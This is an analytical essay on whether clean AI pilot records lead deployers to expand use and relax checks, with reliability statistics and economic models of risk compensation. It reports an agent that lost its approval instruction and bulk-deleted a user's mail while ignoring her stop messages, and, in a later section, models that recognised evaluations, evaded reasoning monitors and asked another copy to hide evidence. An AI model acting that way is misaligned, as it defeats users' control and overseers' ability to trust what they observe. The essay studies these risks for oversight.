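# Does good early performance of AI systems lead to riskier deployment later?

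## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

Organisations usually introduce a new AI system with a pilot, in which a few users give it fairly easy tasks and people check most of what it does. If the results are good, they give it more work, require fewer approvals and spend less time checking. Some people who study the risks of AI think this process can systematically lead to more harm than if the pilot had gone badly. A short trial will probably miss a failure that happens once in many thousands of uses, and the failure can then occur after good results have led the organisation to use the system more widely with fewer people watching.

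In a small example from February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, was sorting her e-mail with OpenClaw, software that runs an autonomous AI agent on the user's own computer. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that she tried it on a test inbox for weeks before using it on her real one. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. By her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, the real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which an agent condenses its earlier conversation to make room, and the condensed version left out her instruction. The agent began deleting mail in bulk and ignored the messages she sent from her phone, so she had to run to the computer to stop it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac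 Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as saying she "got overconfident" because the workflow had done well on the test inbox.

Only e-mail was at stake, but the episode has all the parts of the larger worry. A *pilot record* is a system's results during its early, limited and closely watched use, here the weeks on the test inbox. *Autonomy* is how much a system may do without a person approving or checking each action, and Yue believed she had kept it low. An *expansion step* is one decision to give a system more autonomy, more users, harder conditions or fewer checks, such as the switch to the real inbox.

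*Exposure* is the amount and kind of use in which a failure could do harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it more briefly as the opportunity for harm to occur. The kind of use matters because longer tasks can raise the danger even when the number of tasks stays the same. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps becomes chaotic over a 20-step workflow. If the steps fail independently, such a workflow runs without error only about 36% of the time.

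A *rare failure* is a serious failure so infrequent that a pilot is unlikely to show it. A small pilot may miss it by chance, or the pilot may lack the conditions that cause it. Yue's case seems to be the second kind, since any inbox big enough to trigger compaction might have had the same result.

### Three claims

The worry bundles together three claims that need different evidence.

The *expansion claim* is that good early results cause deployers to give a system more autonomy, use it at larger scale, or check it less. Hardly anyone would dispute a weak form of this, since a pilot that could not change anyone's plans would be pointless. The open questions are how much of the expansion the results cause, and whether it goes further than they justify. The best support would come from experiments that randomly assign people to watch a reliable or an unreliable system. If those who watched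 the reliable one then check it less, the system's track record caused the difference. Real deployments would support the claim if, among similar companies, those with better pilots expanded faster. The claim fails if budgets or competitors' launch dates set the pace of expansion whatever the pilot found.

The *per-use claim* is that widening deployment raises the expected harm of each use, which is the sum of each possible failure's probability times the damage it would do. This could happen because the system meets harder conditions. People may also take more risk because they feel protected (risk compensation), reviewers who have seen a system work may check it less closely (automation complacency), and an organisation may come to treat breaches of its own safety rules as normal because nothing bad has followed (normalization of deviance).

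Testing this claim requires a rate of harm per unit of exposure. A raw count of incidents is not enough because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, it combines how readily people report incidents, how much use there is, and how often a given amount of use does harm. For their case study, they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Two entries matched for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 entries were composite accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. When a company publishes such a figure, harm can therefore appear to rise enormously.

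Evidence would support the per-use claim if it showed that harm per unit of exposure rises after deployment expands, and rises more than it does for similar systems that stayed small. A flat or falling rate would count against the claim, even if total harm went up.

The *net-harm claim* is that a better pilot record leads to more total expected harm, net of the harm from whatever the system replaces, than a worse record would have. This claim matters most for policy and is the hardest to test, because it requires estimating both how much harm the old way of working would have done and what the deployer would have done after poorer results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) quotes an expert who asked whether harm meant something absolute or "a causal contrast with some non-AI status quo". The expert's example was a statistical estimate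 of kidney function that, in some versions, overestimates function in certain patients, who then miss out on transplants. Compared with a perfect test, the estimate leads to more deaths. But the plausible alternative may be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover, which makes it much less clear that the estimate does net harm.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how widely the claims can differ. In a pilot, a system handles 1,000 tasks a month and makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000. Reviewers catch 95% of those errors, so one gets through every 20 months on average. Pleased with this, the owners give 100,000 tasks a month to a new model that makes a fifth as many serious errors per task. Reviewers now catch only half of the errors, so 10 get through each month.

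| | Pilot | Expansion, weaker review | Expansion, review as in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Serious errors by the model | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Errors that get through | 0.05 | 10 | 1 |
| Risk per task | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Ten errors a month now get through, 200 times as many as in the pilot, mostly because the system handles more tasks. But the risk per task has also doubled. Although the model makes errors one-fifth as often, reviewers miss ten times the share of errors they missed in the pilot. Reviewers would have to catch more than 75% of errors for each task to be safer than it was in the pilot.

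The doubling also understates the effect of the weaker review. With the new model and the old standard of review, the risk per task would have been 1 in 100,000, so the weaker review made it ten times higher. A before-and-after comparison hides this because the model and the review changed at the same time. Much real evidence has the same problem, since companies tend to upgrade their AI systems and expand their use at the same time.

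So the per-use claim holds in this example, and the expansion claim does too if the good pilot led the owners to expand. The net-harm claim may still fail. Suppose people would have kept doing nearly all of the 100,000 tasks if the pilot had gone badly. If they would have let 50 serious errors through, expansion has cut serious errors from about 50 a month to 10. If they would have let only five through, expansion has made things worse. And if nobody would have done the extra 99,000 tasks, all ten errors are added harm.

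These figures assume that all serious errors are equally bad. Suppose one kind of failure gets past review once in a million tasks and does as much damage as 1,000 ordinary errors. At 100,000 tasks a month, it adds the equivalent of 100 errors a month on average. That exceeds both the 10 and the 50, so the net-harm claim holds again, unless people also make comparably damaging errors. In the pilot, at 1,000 tasks a month, this failure would occur about once in 83 years.

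### Choosing cases by how they ended

Stories in which a promising system won its owners' trust and then did something terrible are weak evidence that trust was the cause, because they include only cases that ended badly. The political scientist Geddes (1990) illustrates this problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* with an example from economic development. Scholars who studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, all of which had grown fast, noticed that all five governments kept tight control over labour, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries for labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth, and countries with more repression tended to grow slightly more slowly. Slow-growing countries repressed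 labour just as often, which the scholars missed because they had looked only at successes.

Accident reports can also mislead because deployers tend to drop AI systems that do badly in trials. Suppose deployers run 1,000 pilots, half of them strong and half weak, and expand 400 of the strong ones and 20 of the weak ones. If 5% of expanded systems later fail badly, regardless of how their pilots went, there will be 20 bad failures after strong pilots and one after a weak pilot. About 95% of the 21 accident reports will then involve a strong pilot, even though expanded systems with strong pilots were no more likely to fail than those with weak pilots. Strong pilots do lead to more bad failures in total, because they lead to more expansions, but the reports are no evidence that expansion made each use more dangerous.

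The reported failures are also an unrepresentative sample. Mengesha and colleagues note that a case reaches a public database only if someone detects the harm, recognises AI as its cause, records it and passes it on. Sudden, dramatic cases with English-speaking victims tend to be reported, but a credit-scoring model that unobtrusively penalises certain postcodes probably would not be. Evidence of good performance is selective too. Slotkin observes in the 2026 essay *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that US rules require operators of driverless cars to report crashes but not miles driven, and that only Waymo volunteers enough detail for a proper comparison.

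A fairer test would list expansions as deployers make them, before anyone knows how they will turn out. For each one, it would record the pilot results, how checking changed, the exposure and harm before and after, and the harm from the old way of working. It would keep the expansions that went well along with the disasters, and would also cover systems that stayed small after a weak pilot. Where a deployer expands every system that scores above a fixed mark, systems just above and just below the mark make an especially good comparison, because they differ little except in whether they were expanded.

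Case histories can still establish the order of events and what people believed at the time, and one good case is enough to prove that a sequence can occur. Yue's account is direct testimony that the expansion claim held for one person. Nobody seems to have counted how many other people moved an agent from a test inbox to a real one that month and had no trouble.

### Who holds the worry, and who fears caution more

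The broadest recent picture of expert opinion comes from a Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, a survey in several rounds in which participants can revise their ratings after seeing one another's anonymous ratings and reasons. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth when all of them picked their top three concerns, but 20th by severity, which experts rated only for risks in their own areas of expertise. The written comments are more relevant to whether good early performance leads to riskier deployment. One expert argued that because generative AI is "nearly accurate", people lose their suspicion over time and end up trusting it for everything, though it can still make very big errors. Another said that firms that buy or license models have reasons to ignore even effective measures against overreliance, and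 expected them to do so. The study establishes little more than that informed people hold the worry. The panel probably leans towards concern, its members have no record as forecasters, and the category also includes emotional dependence on chatbots, which has little to do with pilot deployments.

Breeanna Whitehead, who builds AI systems for executives, told Goldman that most people either trust agents too much and clean up the mess later, or micromanage every output and wonder why they have more work than before.

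Others think that hesitating after a good record is the worse mistake. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argues that the demand for flawless machines is slowing the spread of driverless cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. Crashes with human drivers kill about 115 Americans a day. According to Waymo's own figures, which cover more than 220 million miles, its cars have 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on the same roads. If that holds at larger scale, the net-harm claim is wrong for these cars, and holding them back causes harm. The argument applies only to work in which people already do a great deal of measurable harm, so it doesn't extend from driving, an unusually clear case, to tasks like sorting e-mail.

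The economist Joshua Gans reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, summarised in Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*. Some harms, such as the disruption of education, are hard to assess in a laboratory. If only real use can reveal them, we learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption brings both the benefits and the evidence of harm sooner. This seems right for harms that build up visibly and can still be halted, but it is much less persuasive for a rare failure that is catastrophic the first time it happens.

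The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, accepts that success leads to wider use and counts this as a protection. They argue that organisations require a system to succeed at less critical work long before they use it for consequential decisions, so a badly flawed one fails early, before it can do much harm. They add that adoption in safety-critical fields has been slow, partly for this reason. However, the protection depends on early tests exposing the flaw, and the essay describes a case where they did not. A tool for predicting sepsis from the health-software company Epic looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had looked accurate partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition.

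## What a clean early record shows about rare failures

Epic's sepsis tool missed so many cases that a test on realistic data would soon have exposed the problem. Rare failures are harder to find, because even a pilot that matches real use exactly may be too short for one to occur. We can use basic probability theory to work out how high the failure rate could still be after a pilot with no failures.

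### The rule of three

If a system fails each task independently with probability p, the chance that it gets through n tasks without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can take the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean run to be the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

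After 1,000 clean tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, or about 300 failures in the next 100,000 tasks. The true rate may be lower, even zero, but a clean pilot is quite likely even at rates that cause trouble at scale. A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of a clean pilot of this length, and would then fail about 100 times in the next 100,000 tasks. If it fails once in 10,000 tasks, the chance of a clean pilot is 90%. The disastrous failure in the earlier worked example, which got past review once in a million tasks, would be absent from 999 of every 1,000 such pilots.

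Owners usually want to know how likely the next stretch of work is to go well. Estimating this requires a *prior*, a view formed before the pilot of how likely each failure rate is. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean tasks, the chance that the next m are all clean is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ over all values of p, divided by the average of (1 − p)ⁿ. These averages are 1/(n + m + 1) and 1/(n + 1), so the chance is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

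When m equals n, this probability is about one half. A company whose system has completed 1,000 tasks without a failure has roughly even odds of completing another 1,000 without one, and a 1% chance of completing another 100,000. It can be 95% confident of avoiding failure only for the next 50 or so tasks.

The uniform prior is pessimistic, though, because it assigns only a 1 in 1,000 probability to failure rates below 1 in 1,000. A careful developer may have good reason to think such low rates are more likely than that, but it is hard to say how strong the reason must be.

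### How much testing would be enough

Aviation faced this problem decades ago, when regulators wanted catastrophic failures of aircraft systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether any feasible test could show that complex software meets this standard. They found that, starting from near-total ignorance about the failure rate, software that has run without failure for any period has the same 50:50 chance of running for at least as long again. Concluding that it will probably last a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free running, which is about 114,000 years for a single copy.

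Prior belief can make up for the missing evidence, but then nearly all the confidence comes from that belief. In one of their examples, the software must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test covers only a thousand. A failure-free test would persuade an observer that the software meets this requirement only if the observer already gave it a 46% chance of lasting that long. The test raises this to 50%.

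Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less. Littlewood and Strigini looked at test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and fixes, total testing time was 22 times the software's current average running time between failures. After 130, it was 70 times. The common faults show up first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Any fix can also introduce a new fault, so an owner who patches a system halfway through a pilot should be wary of counting the earlier clean tasks in full.

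Computing has become much cheaper since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that engineers could now simulate very long tests. But it is then uncertain whether the simulation and the program that marks its results are trustworthy. They also complained that other people had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. They had set none, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

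The best-known application is to driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars kill people at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Waymo has now driven a distance comparable to 275 million miles, but much of it with paying passengers, and RAND was asking what one could know before carrying them.

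Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million injury-free miles would be enough to assess the injury risk. The same trial can therefore be long enough to assess a common harm but far too short to assess a rare, worse one.

These figures hold only if distance driven is the sole evidence. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini defending RAND's conclusion on that condition. Other evidence helps, but perhaps less than hoped. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, cite a calculation for someone who is already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target. That person still needs 69 million clean miles to be 95% sure that the cars meet the target.

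### Letting use grow with the record

A system can go into use before anyone has proved that it is safe for its whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this point about aircraft. An airliner type may eventually make hundreds of millions of flights, but it may make only a thousand test flights before certification. At first, regulators need confidence only in the next six months, for the few aircraft that will be flying then. If those months pass without trouble, they become evidence for the following six, with a larger fleet.

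Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out how fast deployment can safely expand after a clean early record. In their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, an assessor supplies only one number, the probability, before any use, that the system has no dangerous fault. The method then spreads the remaining probability across possible failure rates in whichever way gives the worst forecast.

If the assessor is 90% sure that there is no fault, the worst case puts the other 10% on a single failure rate. That rate is low enough that a faulty system had a good chance (about 69%) of running without failure so far, but high enough that it has only a 16% chance of surviving five times as much additional use. The overall chance of getting through that additional use is still 94%, because the assessor gave a fault only a 10% probability to begin with.

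The table compares this approach with the uniform prior. Its last column comes from Bishop and colleagues.

| Further use, as a multiple of the clean record | Chance of no failure, uniform prior | Prior confidence in a faultless system needed for a 95% chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 82% |
| 5 | 17% | 92% |
| 10 | 9% | 93% |
| 100 | 1% | 95% |

A clean pilot record raises the owner's confidence from 82% to 95% when the expansion step is the same size as the pilot. If the step is a hundred times that size, the record adds almost nothing, so to reach the same 95% the owner must have been about 95% sure before the pilot started.

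Deployment can still grow quickly. In one of their examples, the assessor is 80% sure of the test cars and wants a 90% chance of no mishap, which allows each stage three times as much use as the whole record so far. One car can run for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. The nine cars can then run for another 4.3 months before the allowance runs out, and each month without a mishap extends it.

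But a growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. Suppose that five vehicles on a closed site run for two years without a mishap, and that the assessor's prior confidence justifies five times as much further use. That allowance would last the five vehicles ten more years, but only about ten months if the owner starts adding ten vehicles a month. If the owner adds only three a month for the first year, it lasts more than 15 months. An owner who plans by calendar time instead of total vehicle use can therefore badly overestimate how much further use the record supports.

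The method's weakest part is the prior. Bishop and colleagues think high confidence that a system has no faults is plausible for very simple systems, such as a monitor that brakes for fixed obstacles, but generally not for a complex controller built on machine learning. For cars on public roads, they suggest instead using the probability that the failure rate is below some tiny bound. This gives similar results, but only while the planned use is too small for a failure rate at the bound to matter. Even 80% confidence of this kind seems hard to justify for a general-purpose AI agent, which has many known ways to fail.

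Experts can also be confident and wrong. The original control software of the Ariane 5 rocket passed an expensive development and checking process, yet it was certain to destroy the rocket. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as other cases where the safety assessment before operation was badly mistaken.

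The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, but AI companies often change one or both when they expand. An old record keeps some value after a change, but that value is limited. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an autonomous vehicle has completed 200 clean scenarios in new conditions. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises confidence in the vehicle from 84% to 90%, but confidence then levels off, however long the old record grows. The new conditions in this example were milder than the old ones, whereas expansion usually brings harsher conditions.

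Finally, a single mishap destroys all the confidence the method has built up. Bishop and colleagues think this is right early on, when a serious accident would be a very strong warning. But with enough use, even an acceptably safe car will eventually crash, so the method suits only the early stages of a rollout.

### Why a pilot flatters

All of this arithmetic assumes that the pilot's results are unbiased. Real pilots tend to look better than they should, for at least three reasons.

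A clean early record can be due to luck. Suppose a company tries ten systems on 100 tasks each, and every system has a 1% chance of failing on each task. Each system has a 37% chance of a clean record, so the chance that at least one has a clean record is about 99%. The company will naturally pick one with a clean record, but that system will still fail about 1% of the time, as the others would have.

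The rule of three also gives too low a bound when a system is chosen as the best of several. If ten systems each failed 3% of the time, which is the rule's upper bound after 100 clean tasks, any given one would have about a 5% chance of a clean record, but the chance that at least one of the ten would have a clean record is 39%. For 95% confidence about the best of ten pilots, the bound has to be about 5.3/n instead of 3/n. A better remedy is to look at the results of the systems that weren't chosen. If the ten systems are much alike, their combined total of roughly ten failures in 1,000 tasks is a good guide to how the chosen one will do.

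The same thing happens if ten firms run one pilot each and only those with clean records expand, even though no single company is choosing among the pilots. Systems that expand after a lucky pilot will on average do worse afterwards, even if nobody relaxes any checks and the work gets no harder. A rise in the measured failure rate after expansion is therefore weak evidence for the per-use claim that expansion makes each use more dangerous.

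Pilots also tend to take place where conditions are good. The clearest measurement comes from Opower's energy-saving programme, which sent American households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examines 111 randomised trials of these reports, covering 8.6 million households, and uses the first ten sites, with 508,000 households, to predict the savings at the next 101. Even after adjusting for differences between the households, the predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, which is a large error given that the press put the programme's savings at about 2%. Nationwide, the difference would be worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity.

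The early results were misleading partly because utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas signed up first, and their customers responded more. Within a given area, utilities often began with the heaviest energy users, who had the most to save, and extended the programme to everyone else later. Allcott points out that this was sensible. Pilots can mislead even when nobody has rigged them, and these did so despite covering half a million households.

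Allcott also describes a case in which lives were at stake. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck, and admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. The trials went well, and use of the operation nearly doubled. A later study of a broader set of hospitals found significantly higher death rates at those outside the trials, and drugs might have been better for some patients. The per-use claim seems to hold here in a simple form, since the average operation became more dangerous as it spread to less skilled hospitals.

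With AI systems, the worst case is a condition that the pilot leaves out, as Summer Yue's test inbox left out compaction. Suppose that a tenth of real tasks are of a difficult kind on which the system fails 2% of the time, and the pilot includes none of them. Even after a million clean pilot tasks, the system would still fail on one in every 500 tasks in wider use. A very long clean run may even be a sign that the tests are too alike. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a cautious assessor who doubts whether the tests are independent eventually becomes less confident as clean results accumulate. If a few failures turn up, the assessor's confidence can keep growing.

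A capable AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which ordinary software seldom does. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its newest models, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of frontier models, had already written in its June report on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. The incidents that OpenAI had reported to METR included attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

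If a model behaves well only when it believes someone is watching, more clean tasks under observation are no evidence of how it will behave later, and expanding its use by removing reviewers also removes the condition that kept the record clean. METR thinks that a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle the matter, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems. A pilot on ordinary work probably gives a model fewer clues that it is being watched than a laboratory test does, so the problem may be smaller there, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. OpenAI conceded the general point in September, when it added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

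### What a good record does prove

If the pilot resembles later use, 1,000 clean tasks practically rule out common failures. A system that fails once in 100 tasks would complete 1,000 without a failure only about four times in 100,000. But the pilot can't distinguish one low failure rate from another. A system that fails once in a million tasks is only about 10% more likely to have a clean pilot than one that fails once in 10,000. At 100,000 tasks a month, however, the first would average about one failure a year and the second ten a month.

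A clean record also justifies some expansion. As long as the tests are independent and the conditions stay the same, it is always better news than a record with failures. Deployers who expand after good results are therefore not necessarily making a mistake, and the expansion claim is worrying only if they expand further than the record supports. As a rough guide from the table, doubling total use is defensible with decent prior evidence, while the case for a hundredfold increase depends almost entirely on what the owner believed before the pilot.

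Whether an upper bound of 0.3% is good enough depends on what the system replaces. If clerks make a certain mistake in 2% of cases, 1,000 clean tasks are ample evidence that the system makes it less often, and for that mistake the net-harm claim is probably wrong. If people make a much worse mistake once in a million cases, the same pilot can't show that the system is as good. An owner can easily have solid evidence that the system makes fewer everyday errors than the staff did, but almost none about the errors that could do the most damage.

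## Economic models of how better systems change their users' caution

An owner with good reason to believe that a system seldom fails also has good reason to use it more and check it less. Economists have long studied the same response in drivers, bankers and office staff. We can use their models to work out how strong the response must be to cancel the original safety gain, and who then bears the harm.

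### Peltzman's drivers and Wilde's thermostat

In 1966 the US government began to require seat belts and other safety devices in cars. The economist Sam Peltzman thought engineers were probably overestimating how many lives these devices could save. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he argued that drivers would respond to the devices by taking more risks.

In Peltzman's argument, drivers want to arrive quickly as well as safely. Driving fast saves time, which they can spend earning money, but it makes a crash more likely. Seat belts make a crash less harmful to the people in the car, so the expected harm to them from driving fast goes down. Drivers then go faster and crash more often, but are hurt less in each crash. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* explains that the theory implies more injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, whom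 the belts don't protect.

Peltzman estimated from US death statistics that the extra risk-taking had cancelled the whole benefit of car safety regulation. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his conclusion that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". But the theory doesn't require the response to be that large, and Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found one much smaller than the safety gain. In an interview with Chris Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He said critics accept the basic theory and argue about the size of the effect.

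The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, that the offset is always complete. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, Wilde (1982) argued that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on its target risk, the amount of risk people will accept in return for the benefits. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this to a thermostat. Drivers compare the danger they perceive with their target, and drive more or less carefully until the two match. On a safer road, they would take less care and the accident rate would end up the same. The theory applies to accidents per hour on the road or per person. Accidents per kilometre can still fall, because people may use the extra safety to travel further or faster.

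Wilde's theory allows an exception when people misjudge the danger. Sweden and Iceland had far fewer serious accidents just after they switched from driving on the left to the right, but the numbers went back to their old trend once people found that the roads were less dangerous than they had thought. This correction depends on people noticing how often accidents happen. If a failure is rare, users may not see one for years, so they could be far above their target risk without knowing it.

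### When extra use outweighs the safety gain

A short derivation covers both theories. Suppose a user chooses an exposure x, which brings a benefit B(x), and each unit of exposure has a probability p of a failure that causes a loss L. To maximize B(x) − pLx, the user increases exposure until the benefit of one more unit, B′(x), equals its expected loss, pL.

The effect of an improvement on total expected harm depends on how quickly the benefit of extra use declines. A convenient assumption is B′(x) = x^(−1/ε), where ε is an *elasticity*, roughly the percentage by which exposure grows when the expected loss per use falls by 1%. Setting B′(x) equal to the expected loss per use, pL, gives x = (pL)^(−ε), and multiplying this by pL gives a total expected harm of (pL)^(1−ε). Harm therefore falls as the system improves if ε is below 1 and rises if ε is above 1.

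The table shows the effect of halving the failure rate. The *offset* is the share of the safety gain that riskier behaviour cancels. If it is above 100%, the improvement increases total harm.

| ε | Exposure, compared with before | Total expected harm, compared with before | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 300% |

Wilde's theory amounts to assuming that ε is exactly 1. He describes the target as the level of risk that gives people the most overall benefit, but in this model that level changes with the failure rate unless ε is 1. So he needs a further reason for the target to stay fixed.

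For AI, ε could be above 1, since a more reliable system may become usable for new kinds of work. In the invented example in the first section, the number of tasks grew a hundredfold while errors per task fell to a fifth. If the lower error rate had caused all the growth, ε would be about 2.9. To measure ε, a developer could give randomly chosen customers a more reliable version at the same price, tell them its failure rate, and see how much more they use it. Ordinary upgrades are much less informative because they usually change price and capability too.

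Even when ε is above 1, a user who knows p and bears the whole loss is better off with the improved system. If ε = 2 and pL starts at 1, the user chooses an exposure of 1, which brings a benefit of 2 and an expected harm of 1, for a net gain of 1. When the failure rate halves, exposure rises to 4, the benefit to 4 and the expected harm to 2, so the harm and the net gain both double. The user would have gained from the lower failure rate even without changing exposure, and would increase exposure only if doing so brought a larger gain.

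This reassurance disappears if the user underestimates p. Suppose that the failure rate has halved but the user thinks it has fallen to a quarter of its old value. With ε = 2, exposure rises to 16, and both the benefit and the expected harm are 8. The net gain is zero, so the user was better off with the old system. With ε = 0.5, the same mistake doubles exposure and leaves total harm unchanged, although a correct estimate would have cut it by 29%. A bad enough underestimate can therefore raise total harm even when ε is well below 1. In this model, an owner who took a pilot without failures to mean that p is zero would see no reason to stop expanding.

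Deployers also take more risk when other people bear part of the loss. With ε = 0.5, a deployer who bears only a quarter of the loss chooses twice the exposure of one who bears it all. Outsiders still benefit if the system itself becomes more reliable. But if a measure protects only the user, as a seat belt does, any increase in the user's risk-taking leaves outsiders worse off. With ε = 0.5, halving drivers' own losses increases risky driving, and therefore expected harm to pedestrians, by 41%. An AI deployer is in much the same position after buying liability insurance, or after a pilot has removed the errors that cost the company money but left those that harm its customers.

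### Why a better system gets less checking

The model so far has no supervisor. Suppose a system gets a share p of its tasks wrong, and each error that gets through costs L. A supervisor checks a share e of the tasks and finds every error in them. Checking costs ke²/2 per task on average, so each extra check costs more than the one before, perhaps because it takes the supervisor away from increasingly valuable work.

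The supervisor chooses e, the share of tasks to check, to minimise p(1 − e)L + ke²/2. At the margin, more checking reduces expected losses by pL and adds ke in costs, so the best choice is e = pL/k, or e = 1 if pL is above k. When pL is at most k, the rate of uncaught errors is p(1 − pL/k), which is highest at p = k/(2L). The table uses k/L = 2%.

| Error rate | Share of tasks the supervisor checks | Uncaught errors per 1,000 tasks | Supervisor's total cost per 1,000 tasks, in units of L |
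|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 0 | 10 |
| 1.5% | 75% | 3.75 | 9.4 |
| 1% | 50% | 5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5% | 25% | 3.75 | 4.4 |
| 0.2% | 10% | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The middling system is the most dangerous. The worst one makes so many errors that the supervisor checks everything, and the best makes so few that checking almost nothing does little harm. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% makes each use riskier, as in the per-use claim, but cutting it from 1% to 0.2% makes each use safer again. The supervisor's total cost falls with each improvement in the table, so a supervisor who bears the whole loss should welcome them all. Customers who bear the losses from uncaught errors would prefer the 2% system to any of the others.

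In the first section's example, the share of errors that reviewers caught fell from 95% to 50%. If a supervisor had followed this model, that share would have fallen to 19%, and the risk per task would have more than tripled instead of doubling.

Misjudging p is harmful here too. If a good pilot leads the supervisor to believe that the error rate is 0.2% when it is really 1%, nine errors per 1,000 tasks get through instead of five.

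The model assumes that checking falls in proportion to the error rate, which may be wrong. Suppose instead that a 1% fall in the error rate reduces checking by η%. If the supervisor checks a share e of the tasks, a small improvement lets more errors through whenever e(1 + η) is above 1. If η is 1, as in the model, this happens when the supervisor checks more than half of the tasks. If η is 0.5, it happens above two thirds, and if η is zero, it never happens. An experiment could measure e and η by randomly assigning people to systems with different error rates and counting the errors they catch. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people put in less effort when an AI's predictions are confident.

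Total harm also depends on volume. Going from 1% to 0.2% in the table cuts uncaught errors per task by a factor of 2.8, so total uncaught errors still rise if the number of tasks grows by more than that. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI triples the number of applications that a review agency receives and better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that even well-motivated reviewers have limited capacity, so a team of fixed size has to check a smaller share of the work as volume grows.

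Srivastava and Sah (2026) give a more general formula, which they call a Bayesian framework, in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. The expected loss per decision is the probability of a failure, times the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, times the average damage when harm occurs, or P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]. In the checking model, the middle term is the share of tasks that the supervisor leaves unchecked.

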